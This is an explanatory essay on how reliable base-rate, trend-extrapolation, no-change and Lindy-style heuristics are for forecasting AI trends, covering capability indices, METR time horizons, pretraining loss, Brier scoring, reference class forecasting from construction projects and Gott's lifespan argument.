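# How reliable are base-rate and Lindy-style heuristics for forecasting AI trends?

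## What base-rate and Lindy-style forecasts are

A base-rate forecast estimates the chance of an outcome from how often it occurred in similar past cases. A Lindy-style forecast estimates how much longer something will last from how long it has lasted so far. Both require little calculation and leave out nearly everything a specialist would know about the case at hand. People who forecast artificial intelligence rely heavily on both, and on the related assumptions that a quantity will stay the same or that it will keep changing at its past rate.

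The usual terms, *outside view* and *inside view*, come from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A forecaster taking the outside view predicts a case from the record of similar cases, without modelling its particulars, while one taking the inside view reasons from those particulars. Suppose an AI company announces that its next model will come out in March. A forecaster taking the inside view asks whether the training run has finished, how testing is going and whether the company has enough chips to serve the model. One taking the outside view asks how often companies have kept to such dates. The inside view uses more information, but it also makes people more likely to assume that every step will go to plan, so the standard advice is to start from the outside view and adjust for the particulars.

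That advice is harder to follow than it sounds, because a case rarely has only one outside view. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by a superforecaster (someone whom tournament organisers selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments), tries to find one for the price of Tesla shares. The price had spent 90% of the previous year between $200 and $1,000, but it was $1,800 on the day of writing, so the count was correct but useless for forecasting. Deciding which past cases resemble the present one already takes some model of how the world works, so every outside view includes a little of the inside view.

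### The four rules

The simplest rule is the *no-change forecast*, which predicts that a quantity will stay at its latest value. For example, if the best open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) trails the best closed model by four months today, the forecast is that the gap will still be four months a year from now. This rule can be hard to beat when a quantity wanders up and down without a clear direction.

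*Trend extrapolation* also predicts a value, but it holds the rate of change fixed instead of the level. For steady percentage growth the formula is

future value = latest value × 2^(t/d)

where t is the time ahead and d is the *doubling time*, the time the quantity takes to double. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a real case. In January 2026 the question was how long a software task AI would be able to complete, half the time, by the end of the year. The best measured model then managed tasks that take a human engineer about five hours. With a doubling time of seven months, a year holds about 1.7 doublings, and 5 × 2^1.7 comes to roughly 16 hours. (The no-change forecast would have been five.) Cotra put the long-run trend at somewhat less than 20 hours, then raised the median forecast to 24 because recent growth might have been faster. By early March even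 that looked much too low to Cotra: a model released two and a half months after the five-hour one had come in at about 12 hours.

A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in a defined set of past cases, called the *reference class*. A base-rate forecast uses that frequency as the probability of a future event. For example, if the lead in AI model scores had changed from one company to another in 6 of the last 20 quarters, the forecast that a different company will lead three months from now would be 30%.

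Age-based estimates are for a third kind of question, how long something will last. The *Lindy effect* is the tendency of some kinds of things to have a longer expected remaining life the older they get. In the crudest version of the rule, expected remaining life equals current age. For example, Google researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design that underlies most of today's language models, in June 2017. It was nine and a half years old in December 2026, so by this rule it would be expected to remain the dominant design until about the middle of 2036. The rule works only if the *hazard rate* (the chance per unit of time that something ends, given that it has lasted until now) falls with age. It doesn't work for adult humans, whose risk of dying rises with age.

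Each of these four rules assumes that something about the past will stay constant, and each fails when it changes. A base rate assumes a constant frequency, a trend line a constant rate of change, a no-change forecast a constant level, and an age-based estimate a constant pattern of survival. A commenter on *Multitudinous outside views* compared the first two by saying that base-rate forecasting takes the "zeroth derivative" of the past and a fitted line takes the first.

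### What there is to forecast

AI has no natural unit, so a forecaster has to choose among several imperfect measures, and the choice affects which rule looks good.

The most familiar measure is the benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. Scores are easy to collect, but they cannot go above 100%, so they cannot keep rising indefinitely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, says benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. After that, the leading models all score so close to the top that their scores no longer show which is better.

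The group's way round this is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), a single scale of model ability that Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes the method as stitching. Models that have taken several tests link those tests together. If the same models do well on test A and badly on test B, then B is harder, and the method can put a new model that took only B on one scale with an old model that took only A. The statistics come from educational testing, where, as Epoch AI explains, examiners had to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) writes out the formula for a sister index of mathematical ability:

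chance of a right answer = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises that to 73%, and two more raise it to 88%.

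The numbers on such a scale have no meaning on their own. Epoch AI set the scale of that mathematics index, to match the ECI, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A single score can also hide differences between domains. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports an ECI of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable leads with 167 to Astra's 164.

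Cotra's forecast used a different measure, the *time horizon*, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes with 50% success. They estimated that the best models of early 2025 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and that the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human times, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

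People often misread this number. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that it doesn't measure how long a model can work unattended, since models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems, and the human times are for capable people who are new to the project.

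Two problems directly affect forecasts. First, a doubling may not be the same-sized step everywhere on the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are a factor of ten. A steady doubling time across that range would be partly luck. Second, long time horizons are hard to measure. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the 12-hour estimate that upset Cotra's forecast had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, say that the abilities that matter for AI research are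 getting harder to measure.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, so it measures an input to the model rather than the model's performance. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10^24 operations.

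*Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 50% gives 0.69, and 25% gives 1.39. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over a large body of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using it to compare developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likes the idea but points out that companies' figures are hard to compare because they split text into tokens differently. He adds that the measure doesn't capture anything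 that happens after pretraining.

### How language models have improved

What developers do after pretraining matters a great deal. For years they improved language models mainly with larger pretraining runs, using more text, parameters and compute. Then they put much more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They also let models work through a problem at length before answering. The resulting models are called *reasoning models*. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures from around the time these models arrived in 2024, but cautions that several changes came within the same few months, so the name covers several methods. Developers also built better harnesses, the software that gives a model tools and keeps it working on a task. In Raschka's account, pretraining supplies the knowledge,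 later training gives the model access to it, and the harness lets the model apply it.

Anyone who tracked only OpenAI's loss figures would have missed such a shift and seen near-stagnation. Mowshowitz notes that the figures barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and training after pretraining. Then pretraining began to improve again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. This means that the probability a model typically gives the right token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is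 an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, though the sample of unseen text used to measure the loss is small.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with equally good pretraining, ECI scores still rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. A trend in AI ability therefore combines gains from several efforts, which start, speed up and stop producing gains at different times. When the mix changes, this can cause a *regime change*, a lasting change in the process that generates a trend, which appears as a jump in the trend's level or a change in its slope. All four rules forecast from the past, and a regime change makes part of that past irrelevant.

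### How to tell a good forecast from a bad one

One forecast is little evidence of a forecaster's skill. If someone gives an event a 30% chance and it happens, the estimate may still have been right. Judging a forecaster requires looking for two different strengths across a set of forecasts.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. About 80% of the events a well-calibrated forecaster calls 80% likely should occur. Accuracy is how close forecasts are to what happened. Suppose five of ten yes-or-no questions about AI turn out yes. Ann says 50% every time, so her calibration is perfect, but her forecasts don't distinguish one question from another. Ben says 80% on five questions, four of which turn out yes, and 20% on the other five, one of which does. He is also perfectly calibrated, and his forecasts separate the likely events from the unlikely ones.

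The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures the difference. Each forecast is a probability between 0 and 1, and each outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average squared gap between the two over all the questions. Zero is perfect, and lower is better. Ann gets 0.25. Ben gets 0.04 on each of the eight questions where he leaned the right way and 0.64 on each of the other two, which averages 0.16. A third forecaster, Cat, leans the same way as Ben every time but says 95% and 5%, and she scores about 0.18. She does worse than Ben because she is overconfident, but she still beats Ann, who is perfectly calibrated.

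A Brier score means little without something to compare it with. If only one event in ten happens, a person who knows only that rate and says 10% every time scores 0.09. That looks far better than Ben's 0.16, but only because the questions were easier. A fair test compares the forecaster with a mechanical rule on the same questions, and some experts do worse than the rule. *Multitudinous outside views* includes a superforecaster's recollection of tournament colleagues who built their own models of asset prices. Odds taken directly from the prices of traded options beat those models by a wide margin.

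Forecasts of quantities are usually scored by the size of their error, and any ranges given can be checked too. Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles for the end of 2026 were about 15 and 40 hours, and a calibrated forecaster's 20th-to-80th percentile ranges should contain the true value 60% of the time. Rules have an advantage over human forecasters because anyone can run them on past data. In a *backtest*, an analyst fits a rule to data up to some past date and scores its predictions of what followed. Epoch AI backtested eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It moved the cut-off forward one data point at a time and judged the curves mainly on their errors over the following six months.

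A rule that forecasts well over six months may do badly over three years. A rule that suits chip purchases, which companies plan well ahead, may not suit benchmark scores, which cannot rise above a maximum. Forecasters therefore need to know for which quantities, over what period and under what conditions each rule is reliable, and how reliable it remains when developers find a new way to improve their models.

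## Choosing a reference class and turning it into a probability

To make a base-rate forecast, the forecaster defines the outcome clearly enough that anyone could later tell whether it happened, lists past cases in which it could have happened, counts how often it did, and then adjusts for whatever makes the present case unusual. Econlib (2015) quotes an example from the book *Superforecasting* about estimating whether the Renzetti family owns a pet. However much the forecaster knows about the Renzettis, they should first look up the share of American households that own a pet, which is about 62%, and then move the estimate up or down based on the details of the family.

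Making the adjustment in odds helps. A 62% chance of a pet is odds of 62 to 38. Suppose the Renzettis have a fenced garden, and fenced gardens are twice as common among households with pets as among those without. The odds double to 124 to 38, which is a probability of 77%. The "twice as common" is often a guess, but writing it down shows how strong the evidence would have to be to justify a given change. To get from 62% to 99%, fenced gardens would have to be about 60 times as common among households with pets.

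### Where the method comes from

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, set out a version for quantities such as costs, sales and completion dates. They argued that people pay too much attention to the case in front of them, even when they know little about it, and too little to how similar cases turned out. This makes plans too optimistic. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, nobody goes on strike and the weather stays normal. Each problem is unlikely, but if there are ten independent problems, each with a 7% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 52%. A planner who asks how long such buildings usually take doesn't have to foresee the problems.

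Their procedure includes a rule for how far to adjust. Say an editor likes a manuscript and expects it to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. The editor estimates how often he or she could tell which of two manuscripts would sell better. If the answer is 80% of the time, then

predictability = 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6

forecast = 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

An editor who did no better than a coin toss would have a predictability of zero and should forecast 4,000 for every book. Kahneman and Tversky suggested this approach as a way to improve practice, but said it had not yet been systematically tested.

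The best-known illustration comes from a team that Kahneman assembled in Israel in the 1970s to write a high-school textbook on judgement and decision-making. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that after about a year he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the guesses centred on two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had done from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. On that record, the chance of finishing at all was about 60%, and the chance of finishing in two years was close to zero. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but nobody ever used the textbook.

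Kahneman calls the accuracy of the forecast a fluke, and the teams that one man could remember are a poor sample, so this isn't proof that the outside view works. Fox's own guess is more useful, because he had known the record all along and still guessed about two years, like everyone else.

### The evidence from construction

Better evidence comes from large building projects. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reduced the method to three steps: choose a class of past projects, work out the distribution of their outcomes, and compare the new project with it. After inflation, rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. The forecasts had not improved in 70 years, so Flyvbjerg blames optimism and deliberate underestimates rather than poor data. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) points out that working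 out the distribution requires credible data on enough past projects for meaningful statistics.

Planners need the spread of outcomes, as well as the average, to set a budget. Of 172 finished road projects, 80% went over by no more than 32%. A planner who estimates a motorway's cost at £100 million and accepts a 20% risk of overspending should therefore budget £132 million. One who accepts a 50% risk needs only £115 million. In 2004 consultants applied the rail figures to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh with a base cost of £255 million. Its promoter had allowed about £320 million in total, but by those figures needed £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance.

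Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared 39 transport projects approved after that with a government review of 50 earlier procurement projects, and found that the average overrun had fallen from 38% to 5%. That drop doesn't show that forecasts improved, because the two groups were different kinds of project, and a bigger budget is easier to keep to however good the forecast. Calibration, or whether budgets held as often as they were supposed to, is a fairer test. The British budgets were supposed to hold 50% of the time and held 62% of the time, so they were too cautious by 12 percentage points. Park compared them with 68 American projects whose budgets were set by computer simulation. Those budgets were supposed to hold 70% of the time and held 53%, so they were too optimistic by 17 points.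 This favours the method, but by much less than the drop in average overrun seemed to.

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 studies and found generally positive but mixed results. A long case study of a Danish megaproject found no improvement in the estimates. In another study, the method beat other methods only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. Sponsors can also cheat by starting with a lower estimate if they know that officials will raise it.

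### What the forecasting tournaments show

Much of the reputation of base rates among forecasters comes from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In his first large project, which ran for almost 20 years, experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes of a political or economic event, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election (Collins, *Expert Political Judgment*). The later tournaments, which the US intelligence community sponsored, were much shorter. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Tetlock, 2015) covers two years in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. The more accurate forecasters tended to be more intelligent, more open-minded and better informed about politics, and training and teamwork also improved accuracy. Because so many factors affected accuracy, the overall results can't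 show how much base rates contributed.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, analysed four forecasting tournaments held between 2011 and 2015. Each lasted about nine months, with 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date or whether a no-fly zone would come into force in Syria. The researchers randomly chose who received training, which took less than an hour. It improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%, which would lower a score of 0.16 to between 0.14 and 0.15.

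Because the training was assigned at random, we can attribute the improvement to it. But besides base rates, the short course taught people to average estimates, use statistical models, update on new evidence and watch for common biases, and from the third year it also covered political analysis. Chang and colleagues leave the question of which parts helped to future work. The experiment therefore supports the course as a whole, for political and economic questions over periods of months. It didn't test ten-year forecasts or questions about a technology with few precedents.

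One participant's memories suggest that base rates may have helped most on questions about whether a war would start within a few months. In a comment on the Econlib piece, this person recalls easy gains on these questions because others often said 10% to 20% when 1% to 3% was more realistic. If such wars start 2% of the time, a forecaster who always says 2% will average a Brier score of 0.020, and one who always says 15% will average 0.037.

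### One AI question, several answers

Suppose a company approves a budget of $10 billion for an AI data centre. How likely is the final cost, adjusted for inflation, to exceed $14 billion? The answer is relevant to forecasts of AI computing power, because a company that overspends on one site has less money for the next.

Data centres of this size are too new to have a long record. To get round this, Kahneman and Tversky suggested forecasting the percentage overrun instead of the cost. A data centre and a railway differ in cost per square metre, but each has an approved budget and people who wanted it approved. Flyvbjerg's figures give three estimates of how often projects go more than 40% over budget.

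| Reference class | Why someone might choose it | Past overruns | Chance of going more than 40% over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | The company repeats a familiar design | 20% of projects above 32%, 10% above 45% | about 14% |
| Bridges and tunnels | It is one large structure on one site | 50% above 23%, 20% above 55% | about 34% |
| Rail | Power, electronics and buildings must all work together | 50% above 40% | 50% |

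The first two answers are linear interpolations between the published points, so they are approximate. The probability still more than triples from the first row to the last, and each choice is defensible.

Information technology looks like the most natural class, and Cantarelli and colleagues cite an average overrun of 73% for such projects. That average doesn't establish that most of them go more than 40% over, because it would be the same if nine projects out of ten met their budgets exactly and the tenth went over by 730%. A forecaster needs the distribution, or at least the share of cases above the threshold. The forecaster also needs to know whether the $10 billion already includes an allowance for overruns. If it does, the better comparison is projects with similar allowances, such as Park's British projects, which came in within budget 62% of the time.

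Bigger questions about AI, such as whether it will be able to do most paid work within ten years, are much harder to handle this way. One obvious class is past claims that human-level AI was close. Every such claim whose date has passed was wrong, but if one had been right, nobody would still be asking, so the count of correct claims is zero however many were made. Even without this selection effect, a count of zero wouldn't justify a forecast of 0%, and Laplace's rule is a standard way to get a small positive probability from it. Another class is general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine and electricity, that changed most of the economy. Their success rate is 100%, but only because economists listed them after they had succeeded. The list can help estimate how long such changes take, but not how often a promising technology brings one about.

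The third reference class is earlier AI benchmarks. Epoch AI's figure is that a benchmark saturates in one to three years, which would put the chance that AI masters a typical new benchmark within ten years close to 100%. This estimate rests on a real track record, but it measures a different outcome, because a model can pass every test in a benchmark and still be unable to do the job. The three classes therefore give probabilities of roughly zero, 100% and close to 100%, and none of these is a usable forecast.

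*Multitudinous outside views* discusses a similar question, the impact of AI over the next decade, and guesses which reference class two well-known participants in the debate would choose. The economist Robin Hanson would choose supposedly game-changing technologies that had not yet attracted much investment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, would choose the evolution of intelligence, sped up to match the pace of computers. One could at least try to count the cases in Hanson's class, but intelligence like ours has evolved only once, so Yudkowsky's is closer to an analogy.

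### Can the choice of class be defended?

People can choose roads as the reference class if they want a low number for the data centre, or rail if they want a high one, and say either way that they have taken the outside view. Forecasters call the resulting argument *reference class tennis*, in which each side answers the other's class with one of its own and learns nothing about data centres.

Loose use of the term "outside view" makes the problem worse. It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but in discussions of AI, people now also use it for extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a bias they suspect in themselves, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. Any of these may be sensible, but they are different methods with different evidence behind them. Flyvbjerg's data on overruns, for example, don't support dismissing a claim because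 it sounds strange. A forecaster can avoid the confusion by naming the method, as in "I counted 20 similar cases" or "I am trusting the experts". Some people see less need for this. They argue that speakers usually make clear which method they mean, and that deferring to experts and doubting strange claims also rest on a rough sense of how often experts or strange claims turn out to be right. But the evidence for base rates comes from people who counted cases rather than relying on a rough sense.

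Choosing a class is also a problem for ordinary questions. A possible coup can be compared with past coups in that country, in that region or under that type of government, and no formula picks the right class. People trained to use comparison classes still did better in the tournaments. The training had other parts too, but its overall benefit is some evidence that base rates help even when forecasters have to choose the class themselves. This is less reassuring for AI than for politics. A missile test has many close precedents, so most reasonable classes give similar answers, whereas the answers for the data centre ranged from 14% to 50%.

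Another reply is to combine several weak classes. A plain average of the three data-centre answers is 33%. Counting roads half as much as each of the others raises it only to 36%, so the weights matter less than which classes are included. One commenter on *Multitudinous outside views* would rather combine many weak outside views than rely on a single brittle one, but would give less weight to those that hardly apply or that largely repeat one another. Another commenter points out that the number of possible classes is unlimited, and that the ones that come to mind depend on the forecaster's past experience. A forecaster shouldn't be much more confident in the average of three answers than in the individual answers.

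The essay's author replies to these comments that weights are better than nothing but miss the main point, which is that a forecaster must first understand what causes the outcome in order to know what to count. This seems right to me in the data-centre case. An average of roads and rail is a stopgap until someone finds out why data centres go over budget.

### Levels and growth can give opposite forecasts

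The Tesla example from that essay shows why the forecaster has to understand the quantity first, since the same year of data can lead to two bad forecasts. Someone who goes by past prices, which were mostly below $1,000, would expect the price to fall from $1,800 to below $1,000. Someone who goes by past growth, which was about ninefold over the year, would expect another ninefold rise, to about $16,000.

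The author solves this by treating share prices as random walks, in which the direction of past moves is little help in predicting the next one. A forecaster can instead measure how large past moves have been, for Tesla and for similar shares. This gives a range around $1,800 but no confident prediction of a rise or a fall.

Cotra's time-horizon question raises the same issue. In January 2026, a forecaster who used past levels as the reference class would have thought a 16-hour time horizon very unlikely by December, because no model had ever reached one. A forecaster who used past growth would have expected roughly 16 hours, and a 12-hour measurement soon afterward showed that growth was the better guide. When a quantity keeps rising, nearly every new value is outside the old range, so forecasts based on past levels will repeatedly be wrong.

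Levels are the better choice for quantities that tend to return to a typical value. The economist who wrote the Econlib piece bet in 2013 that US unemployment would fall below 5% by 2033, because he thought the country was in a bad recession and not a "new normal". By October 2015 he had nearly won. Someone extrapolating the rise in unemployment during the crisis would have bet against him.

### Tests for a usable class

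A reference class is useful only if the forecaster chose its cases without knowing what forecast they would produce. The simplest safeguard is to write down the rule for including cases before looking at how they turned out. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a similar routine of starting with a large pool of projects and selecting from it by stated criteria. The pool has to include failures. Park's data cover only completed projects, so they omit the worst ones, which were cancelled. In Kahneman's case, a list of finished textbooks would have left out the 40% of teams that gave up.

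Bias can also return at the last step, when the forecaster adjusts the estimate. According to *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017), planners should depart from the record only on strong evidence that their project is better or worse than earlier ones. A team's belief that it is exceptional is not strong evidence, because most of the teams in the record presumably believed the same about themselves.

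A reference class also needs enough cases. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric project, gives 20 to 30 as the usual minimum to start with. Even with 20 cases, the estimate is imprecise. If an event happened in 6 of them, the base rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. With 60 out of 200, it narrows to between 24% and 37%. These ranges assume that the cases are independent, which AI cases often are not. If one new model beats the old record on ten benchmarks in the same week, that is closer to one case than to ten.

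Finally, the same causes have to be at work in the past cases and the new one. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) rules out the method for nuclear plants whose designs differ radically. A question from 2020 shows how a large and accurate class can still fail this test. Forecasters were asked whether Ghislaine Maxwell, who was in jail awaiting trial, would be alive at the start of 2021. One of them began with death rates for American women of 58, which implied a risk of about 0.3%, and argued that no evidence could justify raising it to 10%. A commenter on *Multitudinous outside views* objected that those tables mostly measure natural death, which wasn't the main risk. (Her associate Jeffrey Epstein had died in jail the year before.)

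A forecaster can check a reference class by comparing the new case with the old ones. If the new case differs from them more than they differ from each other, the forecaster has an analogy, not a base rate. Narrowing the class can fix this but leaves fewer cases. For the survival of North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, *Multitudinous outside views* moves from men of his age in the country, to his own family, to dictators of small nuclear powers who had seen Muammar Gaddafi killed after giving up his weapons programme. The last class fits him best, but he is its only member. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that for some questions an expert would have to rely on the particulars of the case alone. One of their examples was the date by which someone would find an effective cure for leukaemia.

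## Estimating how much longer something will last from its age

A Lindy-style rule estimates how much longer something will last from its age alone, so a forecaster can often use one even when no reference class fits. The name comes from Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians met at night to discuss the business. In a 1964 magazine article, Albert Goldman reported a belief of theirs that is nearly the opposite of what people now mean by the Lindy effect. They thought every comedian had a fixed stock of material, so one who appeared on television every week would use it up and soon disappear.

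The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot reversed the idea in *The Fractal Geometry of Nature* (1982), proposing that however much a person has published so far, they will on average publish as much again. In *Antifragile* (2012), the essayist Nassim Taleb extended this to everything without a natural limit on its lifespan. A book that has been in print for 40 years can be expected to stay in print for another 40, and if it lasts ten more, it can then be expected to last another 50. *Lindy's Law* (Eliazar, 2017) connected the idea to a family of probability distributions, and *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) worked out which processes can produce this pattern.

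### Three versions of the claim

People use the name "Lindy effect" for three different claims. The broadest is only that remaining life grows with age. The other two are narrower and similar, but they can't both be true. One is that the mean remaining life equals the age. The other is that the median does, so half of all things of a given age last at least that long again.

To see why, start with the median. Let S(t) be the chance that something now aged t0 is still going at age t. If the median remaining life always equals the age, half of the things aged t0 reach 2 × t0. Half of those reach 4 × t0, and half of those reach 8 × t0. The smooth curve through these points is

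S(t) = t0/t

If the chance of surviving to age t is S(t) = t0/t, where t0 is the present age, then one in three things lasts to three times its present age and one in a hundred lasts to a hundred times. The mean remaining life is infinite, because each doubling of age halves the number of survivors but also doubles the time until the next doubling, so every doubling adds the same amount to the mean. For the mean remaining life to equal the present age, survival has to fall faster, as S(t) = (t0/t)², and the median remaining life is then only 41% of the present age.

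The median version is easier to use. The chance that something of age t0 lasts another m years is t0/(t0 + m). Three-quarters of things therefore last at least another third of their age, and a quarter last at least another three times their age, so half fall between those limits. For the nine-and-a-half-year-old transformer, this 50% interval runs from about 3 to 29 more years.

### Why old things might last longer

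Taleb explains the Lindy effect by saying that some things grow stronger as they survive shocks. For example, an institution may learn from each crisis. Ord shows that the effect can appear even when nothing gets stronger.

Suppose half of all new software tools are fragile, with a 50% chance of disappearing each year, and the other half are robust, with a 5% chance, but nobody can tell them apart. A new tool has a 27.5% chance of disappearing in its first year. After five years, robust tools make up 96% of the survivors, and a surviving tool has a 6.7% chance of disappearing in the next year. The risk is lower because nearly all the fragile tools have disappeared, even though no individual tool has improved.

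The same arithmetic applies to a single thing whose hazard rate is constant but unknown. If the rate is k, the chance of surviving to age t is e^(−kt). A forecaster who considers every rate between 0 and some maximum K equally likely should average over all of them, which gives

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt)

As t grows, e^(−Kt) approaches zero and leaves 1/(Kt), which halves whenever t doubles, as in the median version. So the forecaster's estimate of the hazard rate has to fall with age, but the true rate can stay constant. It can even rise, as long as it rises more slowly than the human risk of dying, which grows exponentially in later life.

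The effect also fades if the yearly risk of disappearing never falls below some minimum above zero. Even the robust tools have a 5% chance of disappearing each year, so a tool's median remaining life never exceeds about 13.5 years, however old the tool gets.

Some evidence suggests that mixtures like this are common. *The Median Residual Lifetime* proves that one kind of mixture of constant hazard rates is the only distribution whose median remaining life rises linearly with age, and applies it to the length of strikes. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) studied knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts, and found that older facts were less likely to be superseded. In the best-fitting model, though, the risk rose to a peak and then fell, so a very young fact could be more likely to be superseded next month than today.

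Taleb later suggested another mechanism, a random walk, in which a thing's health drifts up and down by chance until it reaches zero and the thing ends. A company's lead over its rivals might behave like this. A lead that has lasted a long time has probably drifted far from zero, so it will probably take a long time to drift back. The chance that something of age t0 survives to age t then falls as the square root of t0/t, so its median remaining life is three times its current age.

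For something six years old, the choice between these curves makes a large difference:

| Assumption | S(t) | Chance of lasting another year | Median remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean remaining life equals age | (t0/t)² | 73% | 2.5 years |
| Median remaining life equals age | t0/t | 86% | 6 years |
| Random walk | √(t0/t) | 93% | 18 years |

### Gott's argument and its tests

The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached the median version without considering mechanisms. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that nothing was special about the date of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that it was in the middle half of the wall's life. If so, the wall would stand for between 2.66 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. Gott's 1993 paper, *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, used 95% intervals, which put the remaining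 lifespan between 1/39 of the current age and 39 times it. For the human species, this gave a total lifespan of between 0.2 million and 8 million years.

Gott also gave a second argument, which starts from complete ignorance about a thing's total lifespan. Someone in that position might consider every order of magnitude equally likely, which means giving a lifespan of t a weight proportional to 1/t. Seeing that the thing has reached age t0 rules out every shorter lifespan. For each remaining lifespan t, the chance of having looked at age t0 is proportional to 1/t, because a longer lifespan contains more moments at which someone could have looked. Multiplying the weight by this chance gives 1/t², and adding that up over all lifespans longer than t gives the probability of lasting beyond age t, S(t) = t0/t. As Ord points out, the argument depends on knowing nothing else. Any data on the lifespans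 of similar things would change the answer.

Gott tested the 95% intervals on the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway plays that were running on the day the 1993 paper appeared. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within their intervals. Gott (2007) reported a similar test on the 313 world leaders in power on that day. The intervals were correct for 94% of them, assuming that no leader still in office serves past age 100.

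These results show good calibration, but the intervals are very wide. For a play that had been running for a year, the interval went from nine days to 39 years. The tests also don't show that older plays or longer-serving leaders have more time left. When Gott ran the same check on human lifespans using the world's actuarial tables, 96% of people could expect to die within their 95% intervals, even though an adult's expected remaining life shrinks with age.

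Ord explains how this can happen with the example of someone who dies at 80. On each birthday, a forecaster predicts that they will live as long again as they already have. Every forecast before age 40 is too low and every one after it is too high, so the errors balance perfectly. But the forecast at age 10 is wrong by 60 years, and the one at 75 is wrong by 70. Forecasts from a table of death rates by age would also have been balanced, and much more accurate. The age-based estimate is as accurate as the best median estimate only when survival follows t0/t.

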